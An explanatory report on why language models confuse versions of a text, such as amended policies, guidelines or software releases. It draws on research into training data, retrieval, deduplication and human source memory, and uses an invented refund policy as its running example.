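# Version confusion in language models: why they attribute facts to the wrong edition, version or context

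## What version confusion is

Version confusion is an error in which a language model attributes the content of one version of a text to another. It arises with near-duplicate versions, which share most of their wording but differ in a few important details. Examples include a statute before and after amendment, successive medical guidelines, releases of a software library, and company policies.

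In version 3 of an invented shop's refund policy, customers have 30 days from the date of purchase to return goods. Version 4, which covers purchases from 1 March onwards, gives them 14 days from the date of delivery. Apart from these terms and the version number and date at the top, the two documents match almost word for word.

Customers ask the shop's chatbot about refunds. A correct answer depends on the governing version, the one that applies to the question, which is often but not always the latest. Version 4 governs a lamp bought on 10 March, but version 3 governs one bought on 20 February, even if the customer asks in mid-March, when version 4 is on the website.

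Laws work the same way. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of test questions on 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025, and contrasts such documents with an encyclopedia. When a Wikipedia editor updates a fact, the new text overwrites the old. An amendment is itself an official text that specifies what it replaces and from when. This formal replacement is called supersession. The earlier version no longer applies to new cases but stays correct for the period it covers.

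### Four errors on one policy

Suppose the chatbot tells the March customer that she has 30 days from purchase. She comes back on day 25 and the shop turns her away. The chatbot made an outdated-version error, which means it answered from a replaced version when a later one applied.

The February customer asks three weeks after buying his lamp, and the chatbot tells him that his 14 days are over. This is a later-version error. The chatbot applied the newer version when an earlier one governs, and the customer loses a refund the shop owes him. People easily overlook this error because a chatbot that always gives the newest rule looks well maintained.

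A blended answer mixes details from several versions and matches none of them. For example, "You have 30 days from delivery" combines the number of days in version 3 with the starting point in version 4. A human checker can miss the error because each half appears in a real document.

Finally, the chatbot may give the right rule with the wrong label. It tells the March customer that she has 14 days from delivery "under version 3". Her deadline is correct, so nobody complains. But a clerk who looks up version 3 will find 30 days, and if the chatbot keeps pairing version 3 with 14 days, it will give the February customer the wrong deadline.

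*Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, a study that tested chatbots against the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology, gives two examples of such errors. One answer was based on a 2010 brain death protocol that no longer matches current guidance. Another merged contradictory guidelines on how to examine patients with a small opening between the upper chambers of the heart.

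### How a model learns and reads

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when a training program has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. To reduce errors in these predictions, the program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its neural network act on one another. After a vast number of small adjustments, the weights hold a great deal of information about the world, which researchers call parametric knowledge.

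Training adjusts one shared set of weights rather than storing each document separately. If the shop's website was in the training text, both versions of the policy adjusted those weights through nearly the same sentences. Where the sentences differ, one version made "30" a more likely continuation and the other made "14" more likely. The model could learn to tell the two apart only from the surrounding text, such as the heading with the version number, the date, or a note that version 4 replaces version 3. If a copy of the policy has lost its heading, the model has little left to learn the difference from.

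Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and it also changes the weights. The shop could fine-tune its chatbot on version 4, which would make the chatbot more likely to answer "14" but would not guarantee that it stopped answering "30". The weights don't change between rounds of training. The effective cutoff for a given source is the date that the weights match best, and it may differ from the training cutoff that the developer announces.

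A model also draws on the text in its context window, which Anthropic's *Glossary* describes as a "working memory" that the model can refer to while it writes, as opposed to the text it learned from. The context holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that the user or the system has added. The model uses this text through attention, a mechanism that weighs earlier words by their relevance to the next one and carries information forward from them. If version 4 is in its context, a model can take the number 14 directly from it, whether or not the policy was in its training data.

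Retrieval-augmented generation supplies documents to a model automatically. A search program finds passages that fit the question and adds them to the context before the model answers, without changing the model's weights. The search usually ranks passages by how close they are in meaning to the question, so two nearly identical versions of a document get almost the same score.

### Item knowledge and source knowledge

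A model that can produce both "30 days" and "14 days" for this shop has item knowledge, meaning that it has the content. Source knowledge is knowing which document, version or occasion the content came from. The distinction comes from the psychology of memory. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), which studied how well people remember which of their texts they made with AI, defines item memory as remembering only that one has encountered an item, and source memory as remembering where, when and how one acquired it. People, too, have to infer the source from features of the memory, because memories have no source labels.

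A language model can store a fact without reliably linking it to the period when it held. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 2,003 facts that held for a limited period, such as Barack Obama's presidency. It paired each fact with many dates and checked whether a model gave the answer a higher probability after a correct date ("In 2011, who was the president of the USA?") than after an incorrect one ("In 1998 ..."). The five best models passed between 72% and 83% of these comparisons on average, so the date clearly had some influence on their answers. But the most consistent model got every comparison right for only 6% of the facts.

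That 6% needs careful reading because each fact came with about 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates, and one error on any of them failed the whole fact. The models were also open ones from 2024, well behind today's best. The gap between the two figures does carry over to versions. A model can favor the right period most of the time and still put a fact it holds into the wrong period when the date is worded in certain ways. A shop's chatbot with this problem would usually give the right deadline but sometimes give the wrong one.

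### Where versions compete

The 30-day rule and the 14-day rule can conflict within the model's weights, within its context, or between the two. This three-way classification comes from *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on contradictory information in language models. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses it to organize the field.

Two versions can also conflict within the weights, when the chatbot has learned both refund rules and must answer with one of them without being given a document. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this kind of conflict mainly to contradictory training data. It counts only two notable earlier studies of the problem, compared with a large literature on conflicts between weights and context. "Conflict" is a slightly misleading word here because it suggests that one rule is false, when both are true for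 the purchases they cover. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) describes the task better, as selecting among several stored answers. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single correct ending until someone adds a year. The correct ending is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. Similarly, a refund question without a purchase date gives the chatbot no basis for choosing between the rules.

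A model can also confuse versions within its context, when the search program gives it pages for both version 3 and version 4. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) gives a real example from the documentation of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs. Asked about the stability of a function in version 15.14.0, an ordinary search returned passages from versions 14.21.3, 15.14.0 and 16.20.2. The documentation for 16.20.2 marks the function as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop using it, while the earlier versions list it as experimental or stable. The results therefore included the correct passage alongside very similar ones from the wrong versions. The paper calls the resulting mix-up "version conflation".

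The third place where versions can conflict is between the weights and the context. If the chatbot learned version 3 in training and the shop now places version 4 in its instructions, the chatbot should follow the supplied text. But the context shouldn't always take precedence. A customer might paste in an old copy of version 3 while asking about a March purchase, and a model that had learned version 4 would then do better to object. *Where Knowledge Collides* points out that additional context gives some control over a conflict between weights and context. When both competing versions are in the weights, the shop must first add something to the context to get that control.

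### Telling the causes apart

The chatbot may have told the March customer "30 days" for any of four reasons. It may have learned both versions and recalled the wrong one. It may never have seen version 4. It may have seen neither version and answered 30 days because many shops offer that. Or it may have read its document correctly, but the search program had fetched version 3. The last case is easy to check by looking at what the search returned. The other three are harder to tell apart because they produce the same answer, and they need different repairs.

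*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* describes a nearly pure case of a model that had never seen the new version. Doctors wrote five hepatitis B patient cases for which the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommend different treatment. They tested GPT-4 on these cases only days after the 2024 guidelines came out, so its training was very unlikely to have included the new guidelines. Seven physicians judged the answers, and agreement with the new guidelines was 51% when the model relied on its weights and 91% when it had the new text. Without that text, the model had no second version to confuse with the first, so its errors came from ignorance. Its answers still seemed about half right, so partial agreement with the current version is poor evidence that a model has seen it.

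Invention, where a detail comes from no version at all, is a separate error. If the chatbot answers "21 days", the number appears to be invented because neither of the two versions being compared contains it, but version 2 may have allowed 21 days. A tester therefore needs the document's whole history to call an answer invented, and must trace each detail to a real version to call it blended.

A better test compares answers to several questions. Ask what version 3 allows, then what version 4 allows, each by name, without any documents. Then repeat the March customer's question with the text of version 4 supplied. If each cause acted alone, the answers would look like this:

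| Why the chatbot answered "30 days" | Asked about version 3 | Asked about version 4 | March question, version 4 supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never saw version 4 | 30 | a guess, or none | 14 |
| It learned both versions but recalled the wrong one | 30 | 14 | 14 |
| It learned both rules but not which version each belongs to | 30 or 14 | 30 or 14 | 14 |
| It never saw either version and guessed | a guess, or none | a guess, or none | 14 |
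| The rule in its weights overrides the supplied text | 30 | varies | 30 |

Supplying the text fixes four of these five failures, so an improvement in the last column shows very little about what was wrong. Questions that name the version do show this, but they also give the model a cue, the words "version 4", that the customer's question didn't contain. A model may need that cue to find the rule.

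A model can also guess correctly by luck, since there are only so many plausible refund periods. *HACK* (2025), which sorts models' false answers by whether the model had the knowledge, deals with this by collecting six answers to every question and counting how many are correct. One answer uses the most likely word at each step, and the other five are generated with some randomness. Six correct answers are decent evidence that the model has the knowledge, but only one correct answer is not.

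Comparisons of this kind find errors that missing knowledge cannot explain. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) makes the general distinction between errors caused by a lack of knowledge and errors that a model makes despite having it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested for the second kind using pairs of similar scientists. They wrote a biographical paragraph that fitted both scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked the model which scientist it described. Separate questions checked whether the model knew the relevant facts. Across 2,925 questions and eight model set-ups, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the model was given only the two names as options, and many of the errors came from models that had answered the separate questions correctly. Choosing between policy versions is a similar task, because the model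 must use one detail to distinguish two candidates that share nearly everything else.

Test scores are hard to interpret without the separate questions. In the customs test, Sobhani and colleagues asked the same questions in three ways. Averaged over eight kinds of task, GPT-5.2 scored 35% from its weights alone, 57% with passages from a search and 68% with the correct documents supplied. The 35% could mean that the model mixes up versions or that its training data lacked many of these documents. Sobhani and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which, because developers do not disclose their training data. The 68% is more informative because the right documents were in the context, among a good deal of unrelated text, so the remaining failures lie in finding the provision, choosing the version in force or reasoning about the date.

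Audits of training data show which versions a model could have learned, controlled training experiments show what makes it mix them up, and studies of its inner workings show how it comes to favor one version. Experiments that repeatedly update a fact in the prompt isolate competition between versions within the context. Tests in law, medicine, coding, document search and the training of models on their developers' own specifications show how often the errors occur in use, but they usually don't establish the cause.

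## Source memory and interference in people

Someone who has read both of the shop's refund policies may clearly remember "14 days from delivery" but not which policy it came from. Psychologists have studied such failures for decades in research on source memory and on interference, where learning one thing disturbs the recall of something similar.

### Memories without labels

Memories have no source labels, according to the standard account of source memory, the source-monitoring framework (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993, *Source Monitoring*). People instead judge where a memory came from by features such as a voice, a color, a place or a thought they had at the time. For example, if someone remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it, it probably came from the radio rather than television (*Monitoring what is real*).

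People make most of these inferences quickly and without noticing. In an encyclopedia article also titled *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell describe a slower kind. For example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day and concludes that the memory must be wrong. People tend to make this effort only when a mistake would have serious consequences.

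When people can't remember where a fact came from, they often pick the most plausible source. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a reader who may decide that a claim came from a left-wing newspaper because it sounds like something such a paper would print. People guess correctly this way as long as their expectations match the world. A customer who believes that shops get stingier every year will correctly assign the 14-day rule to the newer policy without remembering where it came from.

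Some psychologists think people do store the source of a memory. Roberts's (2002) review, *Children's Ability to Distinguish between Memories from Multiple Sources*, describes fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people keep both the gist of an event and a verbatim record of its details, including where they came from. On this theory, source errors happen when someone fails to retrieve the verbatim record or retrieves the wrong one. On both accounts, similar sources are harder to tell apart.

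### What similarity does

Lindsay, Johnson and Kwon (1991), in *Developmental changes in memory source monitoring*, tested whether people confuse sources more often when the sources are similar. In two experiments with four-year-olds, six-year-olds and adults, they varied how much two sources resembled each other in appearance or meaning, and later asked which source had supplied a piece of information. People did confuse similar sources more often, and young children seemed especially vulnerable. In the first experiment, for example, children found it harder to say which of two speakers had spoken a word when both were of the same gender.

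Telling two voices apart is still very different from telling two policies apart. Braasch, McCabe and Daniel (2016) studied a closer case in *Content integration across multiple documents reduces memory for sources*. In their study, 55 students read 24 one-sentence claims about social media, each with a source such as a college professor or a blog entry. Half of the claims came in groups of three paraphrases, and the other half all made different points. The students then saw the claims again without the sources and picked each source from a list. On average, they got 6.42 of 12 right for the distinct claims and 4.00 of 12 for the paraphrased ones.

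Some sentences and their sources were identical in both conditions. Students also matched these to their sources less accurately when two other sources had made the same point (1.45 correct, against 2.11). The sentences themselves were no harder to remember, so the extra errors came from the similar statements. In a second experiment, half of the students were warned that people often confuse sources when they read similar statements, but the warning made no significant difference. In a third experiment with longer texts, students recalled more of the content when the texts agreed, but the same students were less accurate about the sources.

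But versions of a policy agree on nearly everything and contradict each other on one detail, and contradiction has the opposite effect. Braasch and colleagues review earlier experiments in which readers paid more attention to sources, and remembered them better, when two texts contradicted each other. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* reports a similar benefit in four-year-olds. So a reader who notices that 30 days has become 14 has a reason to remember which document gave which number, but the contradiction doesn't help a reader who skims the second policy because it looks like the first.

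Noticing a change may not be enough to prevent source confusion either. Roberts, Evans and Duncanson (2016), in *Binding an Event to Its Source at Encoding Improves Children's Source Monitoring*, had children dress up as pirates for a photographer on two days. Twenty-one details changed between the sessions, such as the badge each child wore. In the first study, an assistant told some of the children to watch for the changes. Among those children, the older ones later made more source confusions than the younger ones, apparently because they remembered more details without remembering which day each belonged to. In the second study, the assistant pointed out each detail together with its session, and these children made fewer source errors than a control group. In the refund policy example, the first study's instruction is like telling a new clerk "the number of days has changed", and the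 second study's is like telling her "version 4 says 14".

### Separating memory from guessing

Anyone who measures source memory has to account for lucky guesses. Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, proposed a family of models that estimate memory and guessing separately. Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder developed a widely used variant in 1996, and Mieth, Schaper and colleagues (2020) describe each of its branches in *Memory and metamemory for social interactions*.

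Suppose that a clerk has studied versions 3 and 4 of the refund policy. A tester shows her single provisions, some from version 3, some from version 4 and some invented. For each one she answers "current version", "replaced version" or "neither". Four probabilities describe what she does:

- D is the chance that she recognizes a provision she has studied. The model commonly gives her the same chance of recognizing an invented provision as new.
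- d is the chance that, having recognized a studied provision, she also remembers its version.
- g is the chance that she guesses "current" when she doesn't remember the version.
- b is the chance that she guesses she has seen a provision when she can't tell.

She can label a current provision correctly in three ways. She may recognize it and remember its version, recognize it and guess the version, or fail to recognize it and make two lucky guesses. The model adds up these routes:

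P("current", for a current provision) = D × d + D × (1 − d) × g + (1 − D) × b × g

For a replaced provision, the lucky guess is "replaced", so 1 − g takes the place of g:

P("replaced", for a replaced provision) = D × d + D × (1 − d) × (1 − g) + (1 − D) × b × (1 − g)

Let D = 0.9, d = 0.5, g = 0.8 and b = 0.5. The clerk correctly labels 0.45 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 85% of the current provisions and 0.45 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 55% of the replaced ones. Her memory is the same for both versions, so the 30-point gap comes entirely from her habit of saying "current" when unsure.

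Other clerks show how badly the first figure can mislead. All three in this table have D = 0.9 and b = 0.5:

| Clerk | d | g | Current provisions right | Replaced provisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually guesses "current" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 85% | 55% |
| Guesses evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 70% | 70% |
| Remembers no versions, always says "current" | 0 | 1 | 95% | 0% |

The clerk with no source memory gets the best score on current provisions, so a test that covers only the current version would rank her first. Her score would reflect a guessing habit rather than knowledge, and nobody would find out until a February customer came in with his lamp.

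Adding the other two kinds of question reveals the habit. The first clerk calls 85% of current provisions "current", but she also calls 40% of the replaced ones "current". Guessing contributes equally to both figures, so the difference between them, 45%, is D × d. She claims to have seen 95% of the real provisions and 5% of the invented ones, and the difference, 90%, is D. Dividing 45% by 90% gives d = 0.5. She calls 80% of the invented provisions she claims to have seen "current", so g = 0.8.

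The subtraction assumes that D and d are the same for both versions, but real data may require separate values. The model also treats memory as all or nothing, with the clerk either remembering the version or guessing. The psychologist Ronald Kinchla criticized this assumption and favored signal-detection theory, in which evidence varies continuously in strength. Batchelder and colleagues replied in *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, defending the model as a good approximation. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* compared one model of each type in five experiments that manipulated people's guessing, and found both at least equally valid for measuring the guessing bias. Researchers need to correct for guessing whichever view of memory is right.

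Correcting for guessing can reverse a finding. In a common experiment, people study household objects paired with a room, such as an oven in the kitchen or a frying pan in the bathroom. A person who has forgotten the room will naturally guess the expected one, which makes memory for expected pairs look better than it is. After the correction, source memory is typically better for the unexpected pairs. Schaper, Bayen and Hey (2022) explain in *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring* that people predict better source memory for the expected pairs, so their confidence is also a poor guide to how well they remember the source.

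### Old learning against new

The classic experiment on interference uses pairs of words. People first learn a list of A–B pairs, in which a cue word A goes with a response B. They then learn a second list that pairs the same cues with new responses, called C. The design fits the refund policy neatly: A is "refund period", B is "30 days" and C is "14 days". Proactive interference is the disturbance that earlier learned material causes in the recall of later material, and retroactive interference is the disturbance that later learned material causes in the recall of earlier material. Measuring them takes four groups:

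| Group | Learns first | Learns second | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retroactive interference | A–B | A–C | A–B |
| Control | A–B | an unrelated task | A–B |
| Proactive interference | A–B | A–C | A–C |
| Control | an unrelated task | A–C | A–C |

The controls matter because people learn the first list earlier than the second and would forget some of it before the test anyway. Only the shortfall against the matching control counts as interference.

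In a well-known 1959 version, Barnes and Underwood asked people to give both responses to each cue, so that the new response couldn't simply crowd out the old one. After 20 rounds of practice on the second list, people could still produce only about half of the first-list responses. But first-list responses can come back. In 1954 Briggs had asked people for whichever response came to mind first. Right after learning the second list, they mostly gave the new response, but over the following days they gave the old one more often. Some of the responses that seemed lost must therefore still have been in memory.

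This recovery complicates the common claim that retroactive interference is the stronger kind in people. The claim holds in many experiments that test people soon after the second list. Underwood found in 1948 that retroactive interference was larger than proactive interference after five hours, but the two were about equal by 48 hours.

Proactive interference also grows with the number of earlier lists. Underwood compared published experiments in 1957 and found that people who had learned a single list remembered roughly three quarters of it a day later, while people who had learned fifteen or more earlier lists remembered around a quarter of the latest one. Many earlier researchers had tested the same volunteers repeatedly and mistaken the build-up of proactive interference for ordinary forgetting.

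Proactive interference can also build up within minutes. Keppel and Underwood (1962) had people remember three consonants while counting backwards for up to 18 seconds. They forgot almost nothing on the first trial and began to forget only on later ones. The claim that retroactive interference is stronger is therefore fair for a test given soon after someone learns two lists, but it poorly describes the memory of someone who has lived through ten amendments to the same rule.

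Interference can also leave people with no answer instead of the wrong version. Melton and Irwin (1940) counted how often people gave a response from the second list when asked for the first. These intrusions accounted for only part of the loss in recall, and often people had no answer. Intrusions became rarer after heavy practice on the second list, even though recall of the first stayed poor.

### Many facts on one cue

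Two responses can also compete without either fading. *Relationship Between Item and Source Memory* (Guo, Shubeck and Hu, 2021) describes an older model of recall in which the chance of retrieving an item is the strength of its link to the cue, divided by the total strength of all links from that cue. If "refund period" has a link of strength 3 to "30 days" and one of strength 1 to "14 days", a person retrieves "30 days" 75% of the time under this model. Strengthening the first link to 9 raises that to 90% and lowers the chance of retrieving "14 days" from 25% to 10%, even though the link to "14 days" is as strong as before.

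Repeating some items on a list can make people worse at recalling the others, but experiments have mostly failed to find the same effect in recognition. Global matching models, which compare a test item with everything in memory at once, predict that recognition gets worse as the number of stored items grows, because each one adds noise. Osth and colleagues (2018) note in *The list strength effect in source memory* that these models also predict worse recognition when some items are repeated. A clerk who has read version 3 a hundred times may struggle to recall the rule in version 4 but still recognize it immediately when she sees it.

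In 1974, Anderson measured competition for a cue by timing people's answers. His participants memorized sentences such as "The hippie is in the park". Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three of the sentences. The participants then judged as fast as they could whether they had studied a given sentence. They took about 1.1 seconds when the person and the place each appeared in one sentence, and about 1.36 seconds when each appeared in three. Anderson called this slowdown the fan effect, because several facts fan out from one cue.

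ACT-R, the theory of cognition that Anderson went on to develop, explains the effect with a short formula for the strength of association between a cue j and a fact i:

S(j, i) = S − ln(fan of j)

S is a constant, and the fan is the number of facts that share the cue. With S = 4, the strength is 4 for a cue with one fact, 3.31 for a cue with two and 2.90 for a cue with three, so each extra fact lowers the strength by less than the one before. To get a fact's total activation, ACT-R multiplies the strength of each cue by the attention it receives, sums the results, and adds a base level that reflects how often and how recently the person has used the fact. Higher activation makes retrieval faster and more reliable.

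The formula implies that the more provisions a version has, the less its label helps a person recall any one of them. Suppose the cues are "refund period" and "version 4", and version 4 has 40 provisions. "Refund period" supports the 30-day and 14-day rules equally, so only "version 4" can favor the right one. But that label has a fan of 40, which reduces its strength to 4 − 3.69 = 0.31.

The fan effect can disappear when the facts belong together. Smith, Adams and Schorr (1978) found that extra facts did not slow people down if they fitted a theme, such as christening a ship. Reder and Anderson (1980) found that people were fast because they could judge whether a sentence fitted the theme without finding the sentence itself in memory. When the false sentences also fitted the theme, the fan effect came back. Two versions of one policy always share a theme, so judging by theme doesn't help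 people tell them apart.

### How far the comparison with models goes

The argument about guessing applies best to language models, because it depends only on patterns of answers. A model that always gives the newest rule it knows will do well on questions about current law, just as the third clerk did. Testers can also ask about replaced and invented provisions. The estimates of D and d are less reliable for models, since a model's preference for an answer can be stronger or weaker and may change with the wording of the question.

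The ratio rule for recall also closely resembles the formula language models use to turn their scores for possible next words into probabilities. A model exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so when the probability of "30" rises, the total probability of the other candidates, including "14", must fall. This mathematical similarity gives researchers a reason to look for competition between versions, but it isn't evidence about whether models store facts the way people do.

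The largest difference between people and language models is that people encode episodes. When someone reads a policy, some details of where and when they read it, and whether it was on a phone or on paper, enter memory along with the text. Pretraining supplies only text, which may carry no date or author. A person who reads a copy of version 3 with its heading missing may still remember that she read it before she moved house.

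When a heading does survive, it is text like the rest. Guo and colleagues argue that even in people nothing inherently separates an item from its source, because the item is whatever someone attends to and the source is the other information connected with it. A model can learn that "version 4" goes with "14 days", but only as far as the link helps it predict text, and a heading at the top of a long document helps predict very few of the words below it.

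The comparison also fails for pretraining, because the two kinds of interference depend on which material a person learned first. Developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so a model may be trained on version 4 before version 3 and then on both again. The A–B, A–C design better matches fine-tuning on a new version, or a prompt that updates a value several times, where researchers have measured both kinds of interference. Even in these cases, the slow return of a first list has no obvious counterpart, because a model's weights stay fixed between rounds of training.

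Response times also can't show a fan effect in a standard model, because the model does about the same amount of computation for each word of a given text, however many facts share a cue. If models have a fan effect, it has to appear in their errors or in the probabilities they assign to competing answers.

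## Old and new versions in training data

The shop's chatbot can mix up two refund policies from memory only if its training data contained both. Researchers can check this directly for models whose developers publish their training data. For other models, they can estimate which version a model fits best without seeing the data.

### Dating a model's knowledge

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the effective cutoff and a way to measure it. In the paper's example, a model has an advertised cutoff of 2023, but its answers best match the 2022 tax code.

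Their test relies on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the text has N tokens and the model gives each one a probability p based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of all ln p)

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it is usually lower on text the model has trained on. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested models on many dated versions of the same page and looked for the date with the lowest perplexity.

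They took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages, in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month they measured perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every page, dropped the most extreme values and averaged the rest. The minimum is often broad, so an effective cutoff is better read as a period than as a day. A hundred pages gave much the same date as 5,000, so an organization could run the test on its own archive if it has access to the model's token probabilities.

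The results for eight models depended on their training data. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia were trained only on the Pile, a public collection whose Wikipedia copy dates from March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest on pages from that month. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched pages from mid-2019. FalconRW's developers used web data up to February 2023 and excluded wikipedia.org. The model still best matched pages from January 2020, because other websites had copied Wikipedia's text.

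Newer open models lag even further. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the test on five of them. OLMo2-7B best matched September 2018 and Llama 3.1-8B best matched May 2019, although the training data of both ran to December 2023. Across these five models and eight estimated earlier, the gap averaged 2.71 years. Among these 13 models, the five trained on the Pile were six months off, while the other eight were off by three to just over five years.

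The same study also estimated models' cutoffs from the verb tenses they predicted. It gave them phrases such as "In 2021 there" and found the first year for which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was". This year fell within 0.85 years of the real cutoff on average, and for OLMo2-7B it was 2024. A model can write as if it were 2024 while its knowledge of Wikipedia best fits 2018. An effective cutoff applies to one source and one way of measuring, so a developer who quotes a single date for the whole model omits these differences.

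Testing a model with factual questions gives yet another cutoff date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that GPT-OSS-120B's reliable knowledge of events ended around September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024. The model's own answer was September 2021. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past the stated date.

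### Old pages in new crawls

To find out why models lagged, Cheng and colleagues searched published training data for near-copies of their Wikipedia pages. They kept a match only if editing up to a fifth of its characters would turn it into a dated version of the page, and they assigned it to the month whose version it most resembled. In RedPajama's data, over 80% of the matches were versions from before 2023. Perplexity was lowest around the dates of these older versions.

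One cause is that new crawls contain a lot of old text. Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the web data for language models, takes snapshots of whatever pages are online. A 2023 snapshot includes Wikipedia text dating back to 2016. Adding the latest snapshot to the training data therefore adds more copies of old versions along with the new ones.

The other cause was deduplication, the removal of repeated text, which had left many old versions in place. It could also remove intentional repeats, such as the three copies of March 2020 Wikipedia that the Pile's creators had included. When Cheng and colleagues tested a Pythia model trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp dip at March 2020 was gone and the effective cutoff was earlier. This suggests that repeating a version could help a model know it best. But deduplication also changed the rest of the Pile, so the comparison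 doesn't isolate the effect of those three copies.

These checks need open data. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), published by Ai2, which develops the Olmo models, Marone says the team also analyzed closed models but couldn't verify those findings in the same way.

### What deduplication does to two versions

Developers remove duplicates from training data because repeated text wastes computation and leads models to reproduce it word for word. The simplest method computes a fingerprint of each whole document and keeps one document per fingerprint. If a refund policy is edited only to change "30" to "14", the new version has a different fingerprint, so both versions stay in the data.

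*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) described a finer exact method that finds every run of at least 50 tokens that two documents share and deletes it from one of them. This would cut one of the refund policies down to its heading, the changed words and any short stretches in between, so the "14" might be left without the sentence that led up to it.

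They also used MinHash, an approximate method that compares whole documents. It works in four steps:

1. The program splits each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. The similarity of two documents, called the Jaccard index, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. A 304-word policy has 300 sequences, and changing one word alters five of them. The two versions share 295 out of 305, so their similarity is 0.97.
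2. Comparing all pairs would take too long. The program instead assigns each sequence a pseudo-random number and keeps only the lowest number in each document. The lowest of all 305 is equally likely to belong to any sequence, so the chance that both documents have the same lowest number is 295/305, which is the Jaccard index. The program repeats this with many different numberings.
3. It groups the results into b bands of r numbers each and flags a pair if at least one whole band matches. For two documents with similarity s, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.
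4. It gathers flagged pairs into clusters and keeps one document from each. Some developers check flagged pairs more closely first.

The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025) used 26 bands of 11 numbers, and those of *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web collection, used 14 bands of 8. Applying the formula to five-word sequences gives these chances of flagging a pair:

| Pair of texts | Similarity | 26 bands of 11 | 14 bands of 8 |
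|---|---|---|---|
| 304-word policy, one word changed | 0.97 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Same policy, four separate words changed | 0.88 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Wikipedia passage, six reference markers changed | 0.72 | 53% | 66% |
| 24-word notice, one word changed in the middle | 0.60 | 9% | 21% |

The third row is a passage about the Qing dynasty that Cheng and colleagues found twice in FalconRW's data. An editor had apparently added a reference earlier in the article, which raised every later reference number by one. Six words in the passage have reference numbers attached, so the renumbering changes 30 of its 187 sequences. MinHash could easily keep both copies even though they state the same facts, but it would almost certainly delete one of two refund policies that give customers different rights. If the shop posted only a 24-word notice, MinHash would probably keep both versions.

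Two versions can also remain in the data because the deduplication program never compares them. The *Olmo 3* developers ran MinHash separately on 32 portions of their data, so it could not match versions in different portions.

When MinHash does put both policies in one cluster, the developers' rule determines which one is kept. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) keeps the longest document. Datatrove, a widely used data-processing tool, picks one at random by default, according to *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists source priority, document quality and fixed tie-breaking rules. None of these rules depends on which version is newer.

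Suppose the web holds nine copies of version 3 and one of version 4. If deduplication keeps one of the ten at random, it will keep version 3 nine times out of ten. *Fine PT-PT Web* also gives the document it keeps a weight that grows with the size of its cluster, up to a limit, so that developers can repeat widely copied documents in training. The model might then read "30 days" from version 3 many times and never see "14 days" from version 4.

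Some developers use dates to choose which copy to keep. *Olmo 3* keeps the most recently crawled version, and so does *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024), which retained fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020. But the crawl date is when a program fetched a page, which may be long after someone wrote it. If a forum still hosts version 3 and the crawler visited it last week, that copy replaces the official version 4 from last year. Even when the rule works as intended, it deletes version 3, which the chatbot needs for the February customer. Olmo 3 isn't among the 13 models with dated Wikipedia knowledge, so we can't tell from those figures whether its rule gives it a later effective cutoff.

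### How much near-copies add to memorization

Deduplication leaves many near-copies behind, and they affect what a model memorizes. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured this by inserting artificial 100-token sequences, each with several altered copies, into the training data of four small models. They tested how reliably they could tell from a model's probabilities that it had trained on the original, and worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

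A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. Paraphrases counted for only 0.13 to 0.34 in the one model tested on them. Memorization therefore depended mostly on shared wording, and successive versions of a policy share much of their wording. The models were small, and Shilov and colleagues caution that larger ones trained from scratch may respond more to meaning.

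By this measure, ten copies of version 3 could strengthen a model's memory of version 4 about as much as six exact copies would. But the experiment replaced different, randomly chosen tokens in each altered copy, so at any given position most copies still matched the original. Copies of version 3 all differ from version 4 in the same place, the number of days, so they reinforce the wrong number along with the wording around it.

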